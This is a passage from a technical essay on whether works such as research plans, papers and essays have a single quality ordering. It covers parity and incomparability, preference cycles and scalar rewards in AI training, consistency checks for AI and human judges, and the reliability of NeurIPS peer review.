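Perhaps the committee just doesn't know the true order. One plan may be better by a margin nobody can detect, and A+ may in fact be better than B. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with a case in which little could be hidden from the person judging. Someone finds that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still doesn't taste better than the coffee. She argues that a committee that has thoroughly read two philosophers' work can likewise have positive evidence that neither shows more talent. This reply is less convincing for research plans, because their value depends partly on what the research will find, and the committee has no special authority on that.

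Others think the case shows only that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. This explanation is simple, because everyone already accepts that words can be vague. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but critics have produced many counterexamples to the principle he relies on. Chang argues that the hardest comparisons are not borderline cases, though she admits she knows no quick way to prove that her arguments don't depend on vagueness.

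Joseph Raz concludes from this argument that the two plans are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other relation of value holds between them. In his view, we can use reason to rule out bad plans but not to choose between these two.

Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations holds, but thinks the plans may still be comparable. She proposes a fourth relation, parity, and defends it with a chaining argument. Suppose plan A has 10 points for originality and 5 for rigour, and plan B has 5 and 10. A version of A with the same rigour but only 1 point for originality is clearly worse than B, and therefore comparable with it. This version can be turned into A by raising its originality a little at a time. Chang argues that such a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so A must be comparable with B too.

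Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objects that the comparison changes in an important way when the poor version's originality score passes 5 points. Below 5, it is worse than B in both originality and rigor, so nobody has to weigh one against the other. Above 5, it is more original but less rigorous, so comparing it with B requires a trade-off. The argument was meant to establish whether anyone can make that trade-off.

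Chang could start the chain from a version already slightly more original than B. Boot answers that if the advantage is trivial, a judge can ignore it without weighing anything, and if it isn't trivial, calling this version worse assumes that the trade-off is possible. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, notes another worry, that the chain resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains does. These objections undermine the argument for parity but don't show that the plans are incomparable. Boot adds that parity would leave the choice as undetermined as incomparability does.

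The four readings have different consequences for the best possible work and for the quality gap.

| Reading | Is there a best plan? | Is there a gap between A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes, or several tied for best, but evaluators may be unable to identify it | Yes, of unknown size and possibly zero |
| Vagueness | There may be no fact about which plan is best | Its direction and size are indeterminate |
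| Incomparability | There may be only several plans that no other plan beats | No, not even a gap of zero |
| Parity | There may be only several plans that no other plan beats | The plans differ in value, but neither is ahead |

If the best one can do is find work that nothing beats, revision becomes risky. An editor might replace draft A+ with draft B, which is no worse, and then replace B with draft A, which is no worse than B but is worse than A+. She can prevent this by comparing each new draft with every earlier one, not just the current one.

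Records of people's choices don't show which reading is right. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while deliberating. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), researchers who collect preferences for training AI systems generally don't let people answer that two options are incomparable.

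Repeating the comparisons doesn't settle whether a single quality ordering exists. Suppose A and B are very different plans, and A+ is an improved version of A. Evaluators split evenly between A and B, prefer A+ to A 95% of the time, and prefer A+ to B 52% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit these results, because if A and B have equal strengths, A+ must also beat B 95% of the time. But a true ordering could still exist if evaluators judge two versions of one plan more reliably than two very different plans.

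### Criteria that conflict

The same pattern can arise when everyone agrees about each work's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose reviewers give three papers the marks below, out of 10. The last three columns show each paper's weighted average when the criteria count equally, when novelty counts for half, and when rigour counts for half. In the last two cases, the other two criteria count for a quarter each.

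| Paper | Novelty | Rigour | Clarity | Equal weights | Novelty 50% | Rigour 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6.33 | **7.00** | 5.75 |
| Q | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6.00 | 5.50 | **6.75** |
| R | 6 | 6 | 8 | **6.67** | 6.50 | 6.50 |

Paper P scores 1.5 points higher than paper Q when novelty counts for half the score and 1 point lower when rigour counts for half, so the weighting determines which paper scores higher and by how much.

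Two papers can be ranked without weighting the criteria if one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Dominance gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. None of the three papers dominates another. If P's clarity rises from 6 to 7, the new version dominates the old one but still doesn't dominate Q or R, so a small improvement again leaves P unranked against them.

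Dominance becomes rarer as the number of criteria grows. If k criteria are independent of one another and there are no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen works dominates the other is

2 × (1/2)^k

If two works are equally likely to be better on each criterion, and the criteria are independent, the chance that one work is better on all of them is 25% for three criteria and about 3% for six. In practice the chance is probably higher, because criteria are often correlated. For example, a careful author may be both rigorous and clear.

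Reviewers who partly agree about the weights can sometimes rank more of the work. With these marks, R beats P whenever novelty gets less than 40% of the weight, however the rest is divided, so reviewers who agree only on that limit can rank R above P while still disagreeing about Q. Rabinowicz proposes a similar structure for value in general, in which one thing is better than another if every rationally permissible preference ordering places it higher, and two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either.

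It may be impossible to justify a precise weighting of the criteria for quality. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no set of weights is correct. An editor who must fill one slot in a journal will still choose between two papers. Her choice shows how she weighted the criteria, but not that her weighting was correct.

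Preferring whichever work is better on more criteria avoids choosing weights, but it treats the criteria as equally important. Here it would select R, which beats both P and Q on two of the three criteria. But this method can also produce circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applied it to AI models' results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, using groups of three measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one group of three models formed a circle. The search covered many combinations of measures and models, so this figure doesn't show how often a given comparison produces a circle.

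When criteria conflict, the optimum is a set of works that no other achievable work dominates, often called the Pareto frontier. A work has headroom if someone could improve it on one criterion without making it worse on another. The gap between a work and one on the frontier is a list of differences, one for each criterion. Valid work can still be inferior without any weighting of the criteria. For example, a paper with marks of 5, 4 and 6 is inferior to P, which scores 4 points higher on novelty and the same on rigour and clarity.

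### Consistent readers who form a circle

Three readers can each have a perfectly consistent ranking and still produce a circle when they vote.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | A | B | C |
| Reader 2 | B | C | A |
| Reader 3 | C | A | B |

Readers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, readers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and readers 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each preference has a two-to-one majority. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can occur even when no reader is careless or mistaken.

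Cycles matter because AI developers often train models with a scalar reward, a single number for how good each response is. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no vote is tied, a scalar reward can agree with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. In the example, A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. Without a cycle, one can sort the responses from worst to best and number them in that order. The result covers every scalar reward, not just those from the Bradley-Terry model.

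*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when a reward is fitted to cyclic votes, the winner can depend on which pairs people compared. In the example, the remaining votes put A first if nobody compares C with A, but B first if nobody compares A with B.

The usual method of fitting rewards, the Bradley-Terry model, can also fail to rank a majority favourite first when majority preferences contain no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red wins seven comparisons and blue only six, because all five people prefer red to green. When the model is fitted to every person's comparison of every pair, it ranks colours by total wins,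 so it puts red first. Removing green would put blue first, even though nobody's preference between red and blue would change.

### How likely cycles are

With three responses, there are six possible rankings. Liu and colleagues drew the share of people who hold each ranking at random and found that about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. If at least three people independently rank n responses, and every ranking is equally likely, then

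P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A bound of this form also holds when some responses are more popular than others. In this version, each response i has a weight λ_i between fixed limits, and people build their rankings from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight.

The chance that one response beats all the others falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three readers, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves it. With a large odd number of readers, it falls almost in proportion to 1/n.

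These results are weaker evidence against a single ordering than they sound, because "at least one cycle" can mean a few cycles among many comparisons. If three readers rank ten works at random, each group of three works has a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle. There are 120 such groups, so we would expect six or seven to form cycles and more than 110 to have a consistent order.

The version of the theorem with unequal weights assumes a common ordering. A randomly chosen person prefers response i to response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry model, so a majority of the whole population always favours the response with the larger weight, and there are no cycles. Cycles arise in the theorem because a small panel is an imperfect sample of that population. If the set of responses is fixed and their weights differ, a large enough panel would almost certainly produce no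 cycles. The theorem is a good reason not to rank hundreds of essays with three readers, but it doesn't prove that the essays have no order.

A cycle can persist in a large population only if groups differ in lasting ways, as when three equally large groups hold the rankings in the table above. Whether real readers divide this way has to be tested. In *TASTE* (2026), designers' judgments of AI-generated graphics formed cycles no more often than random rankings would, which suggests a weak shared ordering rather than opposing groups.

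### The Smith set

When no work beats all the others, one can still look for a leading group. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the Smith set as the smallest non-empty group whose members each beat everything outside it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D and E. The Smith set is then A, B and C.

If one response beats all the others, it is the only member of the Smith set, even if some of the others form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, every set of responses divides into tiers in exactly one way. Each tier is either a single response or a cycle, and every response beats everything in the tiers below. In the example, A, B and C form the top tier, D the second and E the third.

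Membership in the Smith set doesn't guarantee that a work is among the best, because a large Smith set may contain a work that every reader ranks below another member. Suppose three readers rank four works from best to worst as follows: A, B, C, D; D, A, B, C; and C, D, A, B. By majority, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, so all four works are in the Smith set, even though every reader prefers A to B.

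For a group of readers, the optimum may be a set of works instead of a single one, and that set may change when the readers do. The size of a majority doesn't measure how much better one work is than another, because it only counts readers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that when readers' preferences form a cycle, an AI system should choose its response by lottery, with equal chances in a symmetrical case like the three-reader example. A lottery is a reasonable way to divide attention between groups, but a committee can't use it to find out which of three plans is best.

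### What a fixed purpose can restore

Elizabeth Anderson argues that ranking all works of art by their intrinsic value would be pointless. Chang replies that people sometimes need to compare such things, as a prize jury must. A jury usually has a narrower question than which work is best in every respect, and that question may have an answer.

Suppose a clinic needs a one-page leaflet to help new parents decide about a vaccination. This purpose makes clarity and accuracy much more important than originality. It also identifies the audience, which matters because trained and general readers may want different things. A stated standard, such as whether parents can correctly explain the main risks after reading the leaflet, makes "better" less vague. The clinic may then be able to rank leaflets that had no obvious order as pieces of writing.

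Even when the purpose is fixed, some works may be hard to rank. Chang points out that a career in public-interest law and one in corporate law may be hard to compare even when judged only as legal careers. Similarly, two leaflets with the same purpose may help different parents, so it may be unclear which is better. Any ranking also holds only for the stated purpose, so an experimenter should tell evaluators what that purpose is.

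Even when some works have no clear order, others can still be ranked if the gap in quality between them is large. Chang finds it hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but easy to say that Mozart was more creative than a very bad sculptor. A paper with marks of 3 for novelty, 3 for rigour and 4 for clarity is worse than P, Q and R under any weighting, even though those three have no agreed order. Si and colleagues needed only this kind of coarse ordering for their tournament, which separated high-scoring conference papers from low-scoring ones.

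Experimenters can still measure part of a discrimination curve by using pairs that differ widely in quality, but results for close pairs are harder to interpret. On a route-planning task, an evaluator who scores 50% on close pairs is missing a real difference. On essays or research plans, the same score may mean that the evaluator can't see which work is better, or that neither is better.

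## Testing whether comparisons fit a single ordering

To check whether a tournament's verdicts support its ranking, an organiser can count how often the verdicts contradict one another, or measure how well a single score per candidate explains them. Neither check shows why the contradictions arise, which can only be learned by having the same evaluators judge the same pairs more than once.

### Counting cyclic triads

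A cyclic triad is a group of three candidates whose verdicts form a circle. In 1940 the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith proposed counting these triads to check a judge's reliability. If a judge compares every pair of n candidates once, without ties, the count depends only on the number of wins s_i for each candidate:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triads. The second is the number of triads with a consistent order, in which exactly one candidate beats the other two.

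Some cycles arise from noise alone. An evaluator who tosses a coin for every pair makes a quarter of all triads cyclic on average, because two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are circles. Now suppose a true order exists and the evaluator gets each pair right with probability a, independently of the others. A triad is cyclic if only the verdict on its best and worst members is wrong, or if only that verdict is right. The chance is

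a²(1 − a) + a(1 − a)² = a(1 − a)

An evaluator who is right 90% of the time therefore makes 9% of triads cyclic, and one who is right 70% of the time makes 21% cyclic. Tossing a coin for each pair would make 25% cyclic, so the 70% evaluator's results look close to random even though the candidates fit a single ordering. Real evaluators make more of their errors on close pairs, so their cycles should fall mostly among neighbours in the ranking.

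Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use the coefficient of consistency, which compares the count with the largest number of cyclic triads possible:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

A ζ of 1 means no cycles. In a large pool, at most about a quarter of triads can be cyclic, so ζ is roughly 1 minus four times the cyclic share. In a small pool, a judge who decides by coin toss gets a ζ above 0 on average. For example, ten candidates form 120 triads, of which at most 40 can be cyclic. Coin tossing makes 30 of them cyclic on average, which gives a ζ of 0.25. An organiser should therefore compare a judge's ζ with the average from coin tossing in a pool of the same size.

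In simulations where the correct order was known, Pokharel and colleagues found that more consistent verdicts produced more accurate rankings. The simulated judges made only random errors, so the same errors caused both the cycles and the inaccuracy. An evaluator with a systematic bias could give consistent verdicts and still produce an inaccurate ranking.

They also had three small open-weight models decide which of two households had the greater need for housing support, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. On 698 records of families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had a ζ of 0.79 and Meta's Llama-3-8B had 0.87, so about 5% and 3% of triads were cyclic. Yet Qwen's rankings agreed better between two runs that used different samples of pairs, with a Kendall correlation of 0.93 against Llama's 0.88. This shows that a judge that contradicts itself more often can still produce a more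 stable ranking. The contrast was weaker on emergency patients, where all three models had run-to-run correlations between 0.895 and 0.897.

Pokharel and colleagues report that the share of cyclic triads stayed constant as the pool grew. This doesn't support their conclusion that the models' errors don't become rarer with the distance between items in the way the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They formed the smaller pools by drawing random subsets of the full one, and a random triad from a random subset is also a random triad from the full pool. The expected share would therefore have stayed constant whatever caused the errors. A better test would count cycles separately for triads whose members rank close together and far apart.

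### HodgeRank

Triad counts ignore how decisively each candidate won. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, developed a method called HodgeRank that uses the margins. Let Y_ij be the margin by which evaluators prefer candidate i to candidate j, such as a difference in marks, and let w_ij be the number of comparisons. The method finds the scores s that minimise

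Σ w_ij (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²

The differences between these scores are the part of the data that a single ordering explains, and the remainder consists of preferences that form loops. HodgeRank divides this remainder into local and global cycles. Local cycles are loops of three candidates in which evaluators have compared every pair, while global cycles are longer loops that can't be divided into such triangles. The squared sizes of the three parts add up to the squared size of the whole, so we can calculate the share that each part explains.

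Suppose evaluators prefer A to B by 1 point, B to C by 1 point, and A to C by 0.5 points. The margins around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. They would add up to zero if each candidate had a single score and each margin were the difference between two scores. When every pair has been compared the same number of times, the method subtracts a third of the total, 0.5, from each step.

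| Margin | Observed | Ordering part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Sum of squares | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The scores are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C, and they explain 1.5/2.25, or two thirds, of the squared total. A beats B and C, and B beats C, so the verdicts contain no cyclic triad. The remaining third arises because A's margin over C does not equal the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. A large remainder can therefore mean that the order is consistent but the sizes of the margins are not.

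The explained share also depends on how the organiser codes the verdicts. If every win counts as a margin of 1, even a perfectly consistent evaluator leaves a remainder, because the margin between first and last is no larger than the margin between neighbours. With one verdict on every pair, the explained share for such an evaluator is

2(n + 1) / (3n)

This is 89% for three candidates and 70% for twenty. An organiser who saw 70% might wrongly conclude that the ordering fits badly. With enough repeated verdicts, a better margin is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate at which i beats j. If the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this margin equals the difference in strength between i and j, and the remainder is zero.

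Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the inconsistency is local, the ranking may be reliable on a coarse scale but not on a fine one. Food critics might disagree on how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them might prefer the second group to the first. The organiser still has to check where in the ranking the cycles occur, because "local" describes which candidates evaluators compared, not how close together they rank. A triangle can include the first, fiftieth and last candidates. If evaluators compare every pair, every longer loop can be divided into triangles, so the global part is always zero, even when the cycles involve candidates far apart in the ranking.

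### What the measured rates include

Studies of AI judges on open-ended requests report very different amounts of inconsistency, partly because they count different things. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) counts a tie as a preference in both directions and excludes only cycles made entirely of ties. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, this counts as a cycle. But that pattern is consistent with a single ordering if the evaluator can't see small differences. For example, an evaluator that noticed only differences of at least half a point would produce it when comparing three essays with true qualities of 7.0, 6.6 and 6.2.

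In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) include this pattern too, and they record a tie whenever the winner changes with the order of presentation. Their main measure is the share of answers that belong to a group in which chains of preferences lead from every answer to every other. One verdict can change this share greatly. If an evaluator ranks seven answers perfectly, except that it prefers the worst to the best, all seven belong to one such group. The measure is then 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triads are cyclic and 20 of the 21 verdicts are right. The 68% they report for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max therefore doesn't mean that 68% of its verdicts or triads were inconsistent.

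They used Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts to train a smaller judge, once on all the verdicts and once after removing those that conflicted with a consistent ordering. Filtering removed about a fifth of the data and reduced the judge's inconsistency from 64.3% to 50.5%, while removing a random fifth had no comparable effect. But the judge's agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Some of the gain in consistency may come from the judge being less sensitive to presentation order, because whenever swapping the order of a pair changed the winner, the filter discarded at least one of the two verdicts.

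Huang and colleagues found a clearer link between cycles and accuracy. Twenty AI models answered 80 questions, each in five wordings, and two AI judges compared all 190 pairs of answers to each wording. Sets of verdicts with more cycles produced rankings that differed more from the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by public votes. For each of the eight categories of question, the researchers then ranked the models using only the half of the sets with the fewest cycles. The table gives the distance from the Arena ranking, where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed.

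| Judge and category | All sets | Sets with the fewest cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, average | 0.068 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5, writing | 0.142 | 0.102 |
| GPT-5, humanities | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| Prometheus, average | 0.083 | 0.070 |
| Prometheus, writing | 0.159 | 0.159 |

Filtering helped on average, but on writing it helped only one of the two judges. Anyone testing whether a single ordering exists should do so before filtering, because discarding the verdicts that don't fit an ordering will make it seem to fit better than it does.

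Another test fits the Bradley-Terry model to some of the verdicts and predicts the rest, then makes the same predictions from each pair's own win rate. If stable cycles exist, the separate win rates should predict better with enough verdicts, because they can represent cycles. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model predicted slightly better on average, even without filtering. But each category had at most 50 verdicts per pair, which leaves a standard error of at least 7 percentage points for an evenly matched pair, so this result can't rule out small but stable cycles.

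### Three sources of cycles

The main risk is treating every cycle as evidence against a single ordering. If an evaluator always prefers the essay it reads first, and the organiser randomises the order, a quarter of the triads will be cyclic on average, as if each comparison were decided by a coin toss, regardless of how good the essays are. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found with GPT-4-Turbo that order effects can account for most of a judge's conflicts.

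Near-ties also produce cycles. If research plans are almost equal, an evaluator's verdicts on them will be close to coin tosses, and different triads will form cycles each time the comparisons are repeated. Paid evaluators may also get tired and answer at random. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, deal with this by treating each verdict as a difference in scores plus ordinary noise and sometimes a large error. Their method finds the large errors and reduces their influence. This is reasonable for judging picture quality, but with essays the verdicts that fit worst may come from a careful reader with unusual taste.

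Conflicting criteria can also produce a cycle, and a cycle of this kind is evidence against a single ordering. A reader might prefer story A to story B for its plot, B to C for its style, and C to A for its characters. If these preferences are stable, the cycle will recur whenever the reader compares the three stories.

An organiser can distinguish these sources by having each evaluator judge every pair in a small pool several times in both presentation orders, then judge the same pairs on one criterion at a time. A pool of ten candidates has 45 pairs and 120 triads. The organiser should analyse each evaluator's verdicts separately before pooling them, so that cycles in the majority verdict aren't mistaken for evaluators contradicting themselves.

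| Source of the cycle | When the order is swapped | When the evaluator repeats the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation order | The winner changes | The first or second position keeps winning |
| Near-ties | The winner changes only by chance | Different triads form cycles, and win rates stay near 50% |
| Conflict between criteria | The winner stays the same | The same triad forms a cycle in the same direction |
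| Disagreement between evaluators | The winner stays the same for each evaluator | Each evaluator keeps a consistent order, and the cycle appears only in the pooled verdicts |

An evaluator can also check for the third source by judging one criterion at a time. If a conflict between criteria causes the cycle, the cycle should disappear when the evaluator considers only plot or only style, and the rankings of the three stories should differ between criteria.

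Repeated comparisons must be able to reveal random error. At a temperature of zero, which Yu and colleagues used to minimise randomness, an AI judge mostly repeats its previous verdict, so an arbitrary choice between nearly equal candidates would look like a firm preference. To avoid this, the organiser can reword the judge's instructions between repetitions while keeping the candidates' work unchanged. Huang and colleagues mainly reworded the questions, which also changed the answers being compared, but they reworded the judge's instructions in a further experiment.

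Confirming a single cycle takes many verdicts. If an evaluator has a 70% chance of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A in each comparison, the organiser needs about 70 independent verdicts on each pair for an 80% chance of showing that all three rates exceed 50%. The organiser should also choose the triad using one half of the data and test it on the other, because some of the 120 triads will look cyclic by luck. An AI judge can supply the required 210 verdicts, but a person who reads the same three stories that often will remember earlier answers. A more practical test with people is to have many readers judge a few triads twice and measure how often those who produce a cycle the first time produce the same one again.

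### Human readers and reader types

Ordinary comparative-judgement data from people contain little evidence about cycles in a single judge's verdicts. With 150 school essays and 750 randomly chosen pairs, the amount that Kinnear and colleagues consider generally sufficient, the judges together compare all three pairs in about 167 of the 551,300 possible triads. If ten judges share the work equally, each completes an average of only 0.17 triads alone. Almost every observed cycle therefore combines verdicts from different people, so the data cannot show whether judges contradict themselves or disagree with each other.

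In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) study disagreement between readers. They combined five collections of short fiction, which together had 1,471 stories by people and AI models, rated by 101 readers. For each reader, they used 17 features of the text, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes in emotion, to train a program to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher. They then grouped the readers by the features that mattered most to these predictions. One group, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, variety of expression and changes in emotion.

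The differences between these groups support the idea that readers may need separate rankings, but some of them may come from the stories or the rating forms rather than from expertise. Each collection used one kind of reader, so business students, literature students and critics rated different stories on different scales. The importance of a feature also doesn't show whether a reader wants more or less of it, so sentence length may matter to two readers who want opposite things. Testing whether experts and other readers order the same work differently would require both groups to judge the same stories on the same form.

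The method can't detect cycles in a single reader's preferences either. Marco and colleagues added up each reader's marks for each story and derived the reader's preferences from the totals. Totals can always be put in order, so these preferences can't form a cycle, even if the reader would have given circular verdicts when comparing the stories directly.

### Consistency without quality

An evaluator who always prefers the longer essay produces no cycles, so its verdicts have a ζ of 1. If its margins are the differences in length, one score per essay explains all of them. Swapping the order and repeating the comparisons wouldn't reveal a problem, because the evaluator would pick the longer essay every time, whether or not it was better. Pokharel et al. and Huang et al. both acknowledge that their checks can't detect such a bias.

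Criteria can conflict even when the comparisons contain no cycles. An evaluator who averages marks for several criteria with fixed weights never forms a cycle, and readers can't tell from the verdicts whether other weights would change the order. Wide gaps in quality across a pool can also hide conflicts that would appear in comparisons among its best members.

Testing whether an ordering tracks quality requires evidence from outside the comparisons, such as a measured outcome or a deliberately introduced difference. A consistency check is still a useful first step, because it can show that the verdicts are too noisy to be worth testing further.

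### What to report when one ordering fits badly

If the cycles come from presentation order, the organiser should average over both orders and test again. If they come from near-ties, more verdicts may separate the candidates, but reporting tiers often takes less work. The data show that each tier is better than the one below, but not how the candidates within a tier rank. The organiser should set the boundaries using win rates from repeated comparisons, because with single verdicts, one mistaken preference for the worst answer over the best could merge all seven answers in the earlier example into one tier.

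When groups of readers consistently disagree, a separate ranking for each group is more informative than an average that may match no group's views. The organiser should define the groups before looking at the verdicts, because a clustering program can find groups even in random noise. The organiser can then fit one ordering to half of the experts' verdicts and another to an equal number of lay readers' verdicts, and see which better predicts the experts' remaining verdicts. If the lay ordering predicts them just as well, and the result is the same when the two groups' roles are swapped, the data don't justify separate rankings.

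If the conflict is between criteria, the organiser can publish a ranking for each criterion. A journal editor could then see that one paper ranks first for novelty and ninth for rigour, and decide how much each matters. This works only if the evaluators can judge the criteria separately. If good writing raises a paper's marks on every criterion, the separate rankings will mostly repeat one overall impression.

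The organiser can also list the candidates that no other candidate dominates. This avoids choosing weights, but the list can be long. With 20 candidates and three independent criteria, about seven remain on average. A single mark that is too high can also keep a weak candidate on the list, so the organiser should have evaluators mark the candidates again and report how often each one stays on it.

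## Expert panels as the standard of quality

Another way to set a standard is to ask a panel of experts in the field. The better of two research plans is then the one the panel considers better.

An organiser can measure a panel's reliability, which is how closely its verdicts match those of a second panel chosen in the same way. Establishing validity, or whether the verdicts reflect quality, requires other evidence because two panels can make the same mistake. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) imagine two committees that make the same wrong decisions because both select papers by the number of references.

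### Averaging several raters

Let r be the reliability of one rater, measured as the correlation between two raters' scores for the same works. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = 0.4 and five raters, this is 2/2.6, or about 0.77. Averaging helps because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel, while what they perceive in common remains.

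| Raters | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The formula can't distinguish quality from an error that raters share. Suppose quality accounts for 20% of the variation in each rater's scores, a shared taste for polished prose that is unrelated to quality accounts for another 20%, and individual quirks account for the remaining 60%. Two raters' scores then correlate at 0.4, and five raters reach a reliability of 0.77, just as they would if the whole shared 40% were quality. But the five raters' average score correlates with quality at only 0.62, compared with 0.88 if the whole 40% were quality. Adding raters with the same shared taste can't raise the 0.62 above 0.71.

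### From agreement to accuracy

Experts often choose between two works instead of giving marks. Suppose a true order exists, each expert picks the better work with probability a, and their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

g = a² + (1 − a)²

If the experts do better than chance, this gives

a = ½ (1 + √(2g − 1))

An agreement rate of 71% therefore implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time.

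That figure is optimistic, because the calculation assumes every pair is equally hard. Experts who all got the same 42% of pairs right and guessed on the rest would also agree 71% of the time, but they would be right only 71% of the time.

Shared errors lower the estimated accuracy further. Suppose that on 30% of pairs both experts choose the better-formatted work, which is the better work only half the time. They always agree on those pairs, so they need to agree on only 59% of the others to reach 71% overall. Their accuracy across all pairs is then about 64%. If there is no true order, there is no accuracy to estimate, and the 71% shows only how often the experts prefer the same work.

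### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has tested the reliability of its reviewing twice. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired its programme, sent 170 randomly chosen submissions to two separate committees, each of which assigned at least three reviewers to every paper. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021) note in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* that committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 37.5%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

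The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, this time without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected by chance. The 882 include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, which count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. Disagreement among all 882 fell to 16.0% when decisions also counted as consistent if a committee had marked the paper as one that could go the other way.

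Srinivasan and Morgenstern expect chance to affect mostly papers near the cutoff, with much stronger papers getting in consistently. The 2021 results only partly fit this. The other committee also accepted all six papers chosen for oral presentation, the highest honour. But of 48 recommendations for a spotlight, the next honour down, 26 (54%) were for papers the other committee rejected, no better than the 51% for ordinary acceptances. The choice of spotlights also depended on breadth of interest, which may be harder to agree on than technical merit.

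Even when each committee was unanimous, the two sometimes disagreed. In 24 cases, all the members of one committee agreed to accept a paper that all the members of the other agreed to reject.

The reviewers' scores allow a check of the Spearman-Brown formula. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model that divides each score into a part common to all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they corrected for leniency, the common and personal parts each explained about half of the variation, which makes a single reviewer's reliability about 0.5. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' scores. But each committee's score was an average over at least three reviewers, and by the formula such averages should correlate at about 0.75. Applied in reverse to the observed 0.55, the formula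 gives a single-reviewer reliability of only about 0.29.

Reviewers seem to agree more with members of their own committee than with members of another. This could happen if, for example, they adjust their scores after discussing a paper. It would explain why a simulation by Cortes and Lawrence, which assumed independent reviewers, overestimated agreement between committees. The simulation predicted that a second committee would accept about 62% of the first one's choices, but the observed figure was about half. If scores follow a bell curve, 62% corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between the committees' scores, while a correlation of 0.55 predicts 49%. The observed figure is uncertain because each committee accepted only a little over 40 papers.

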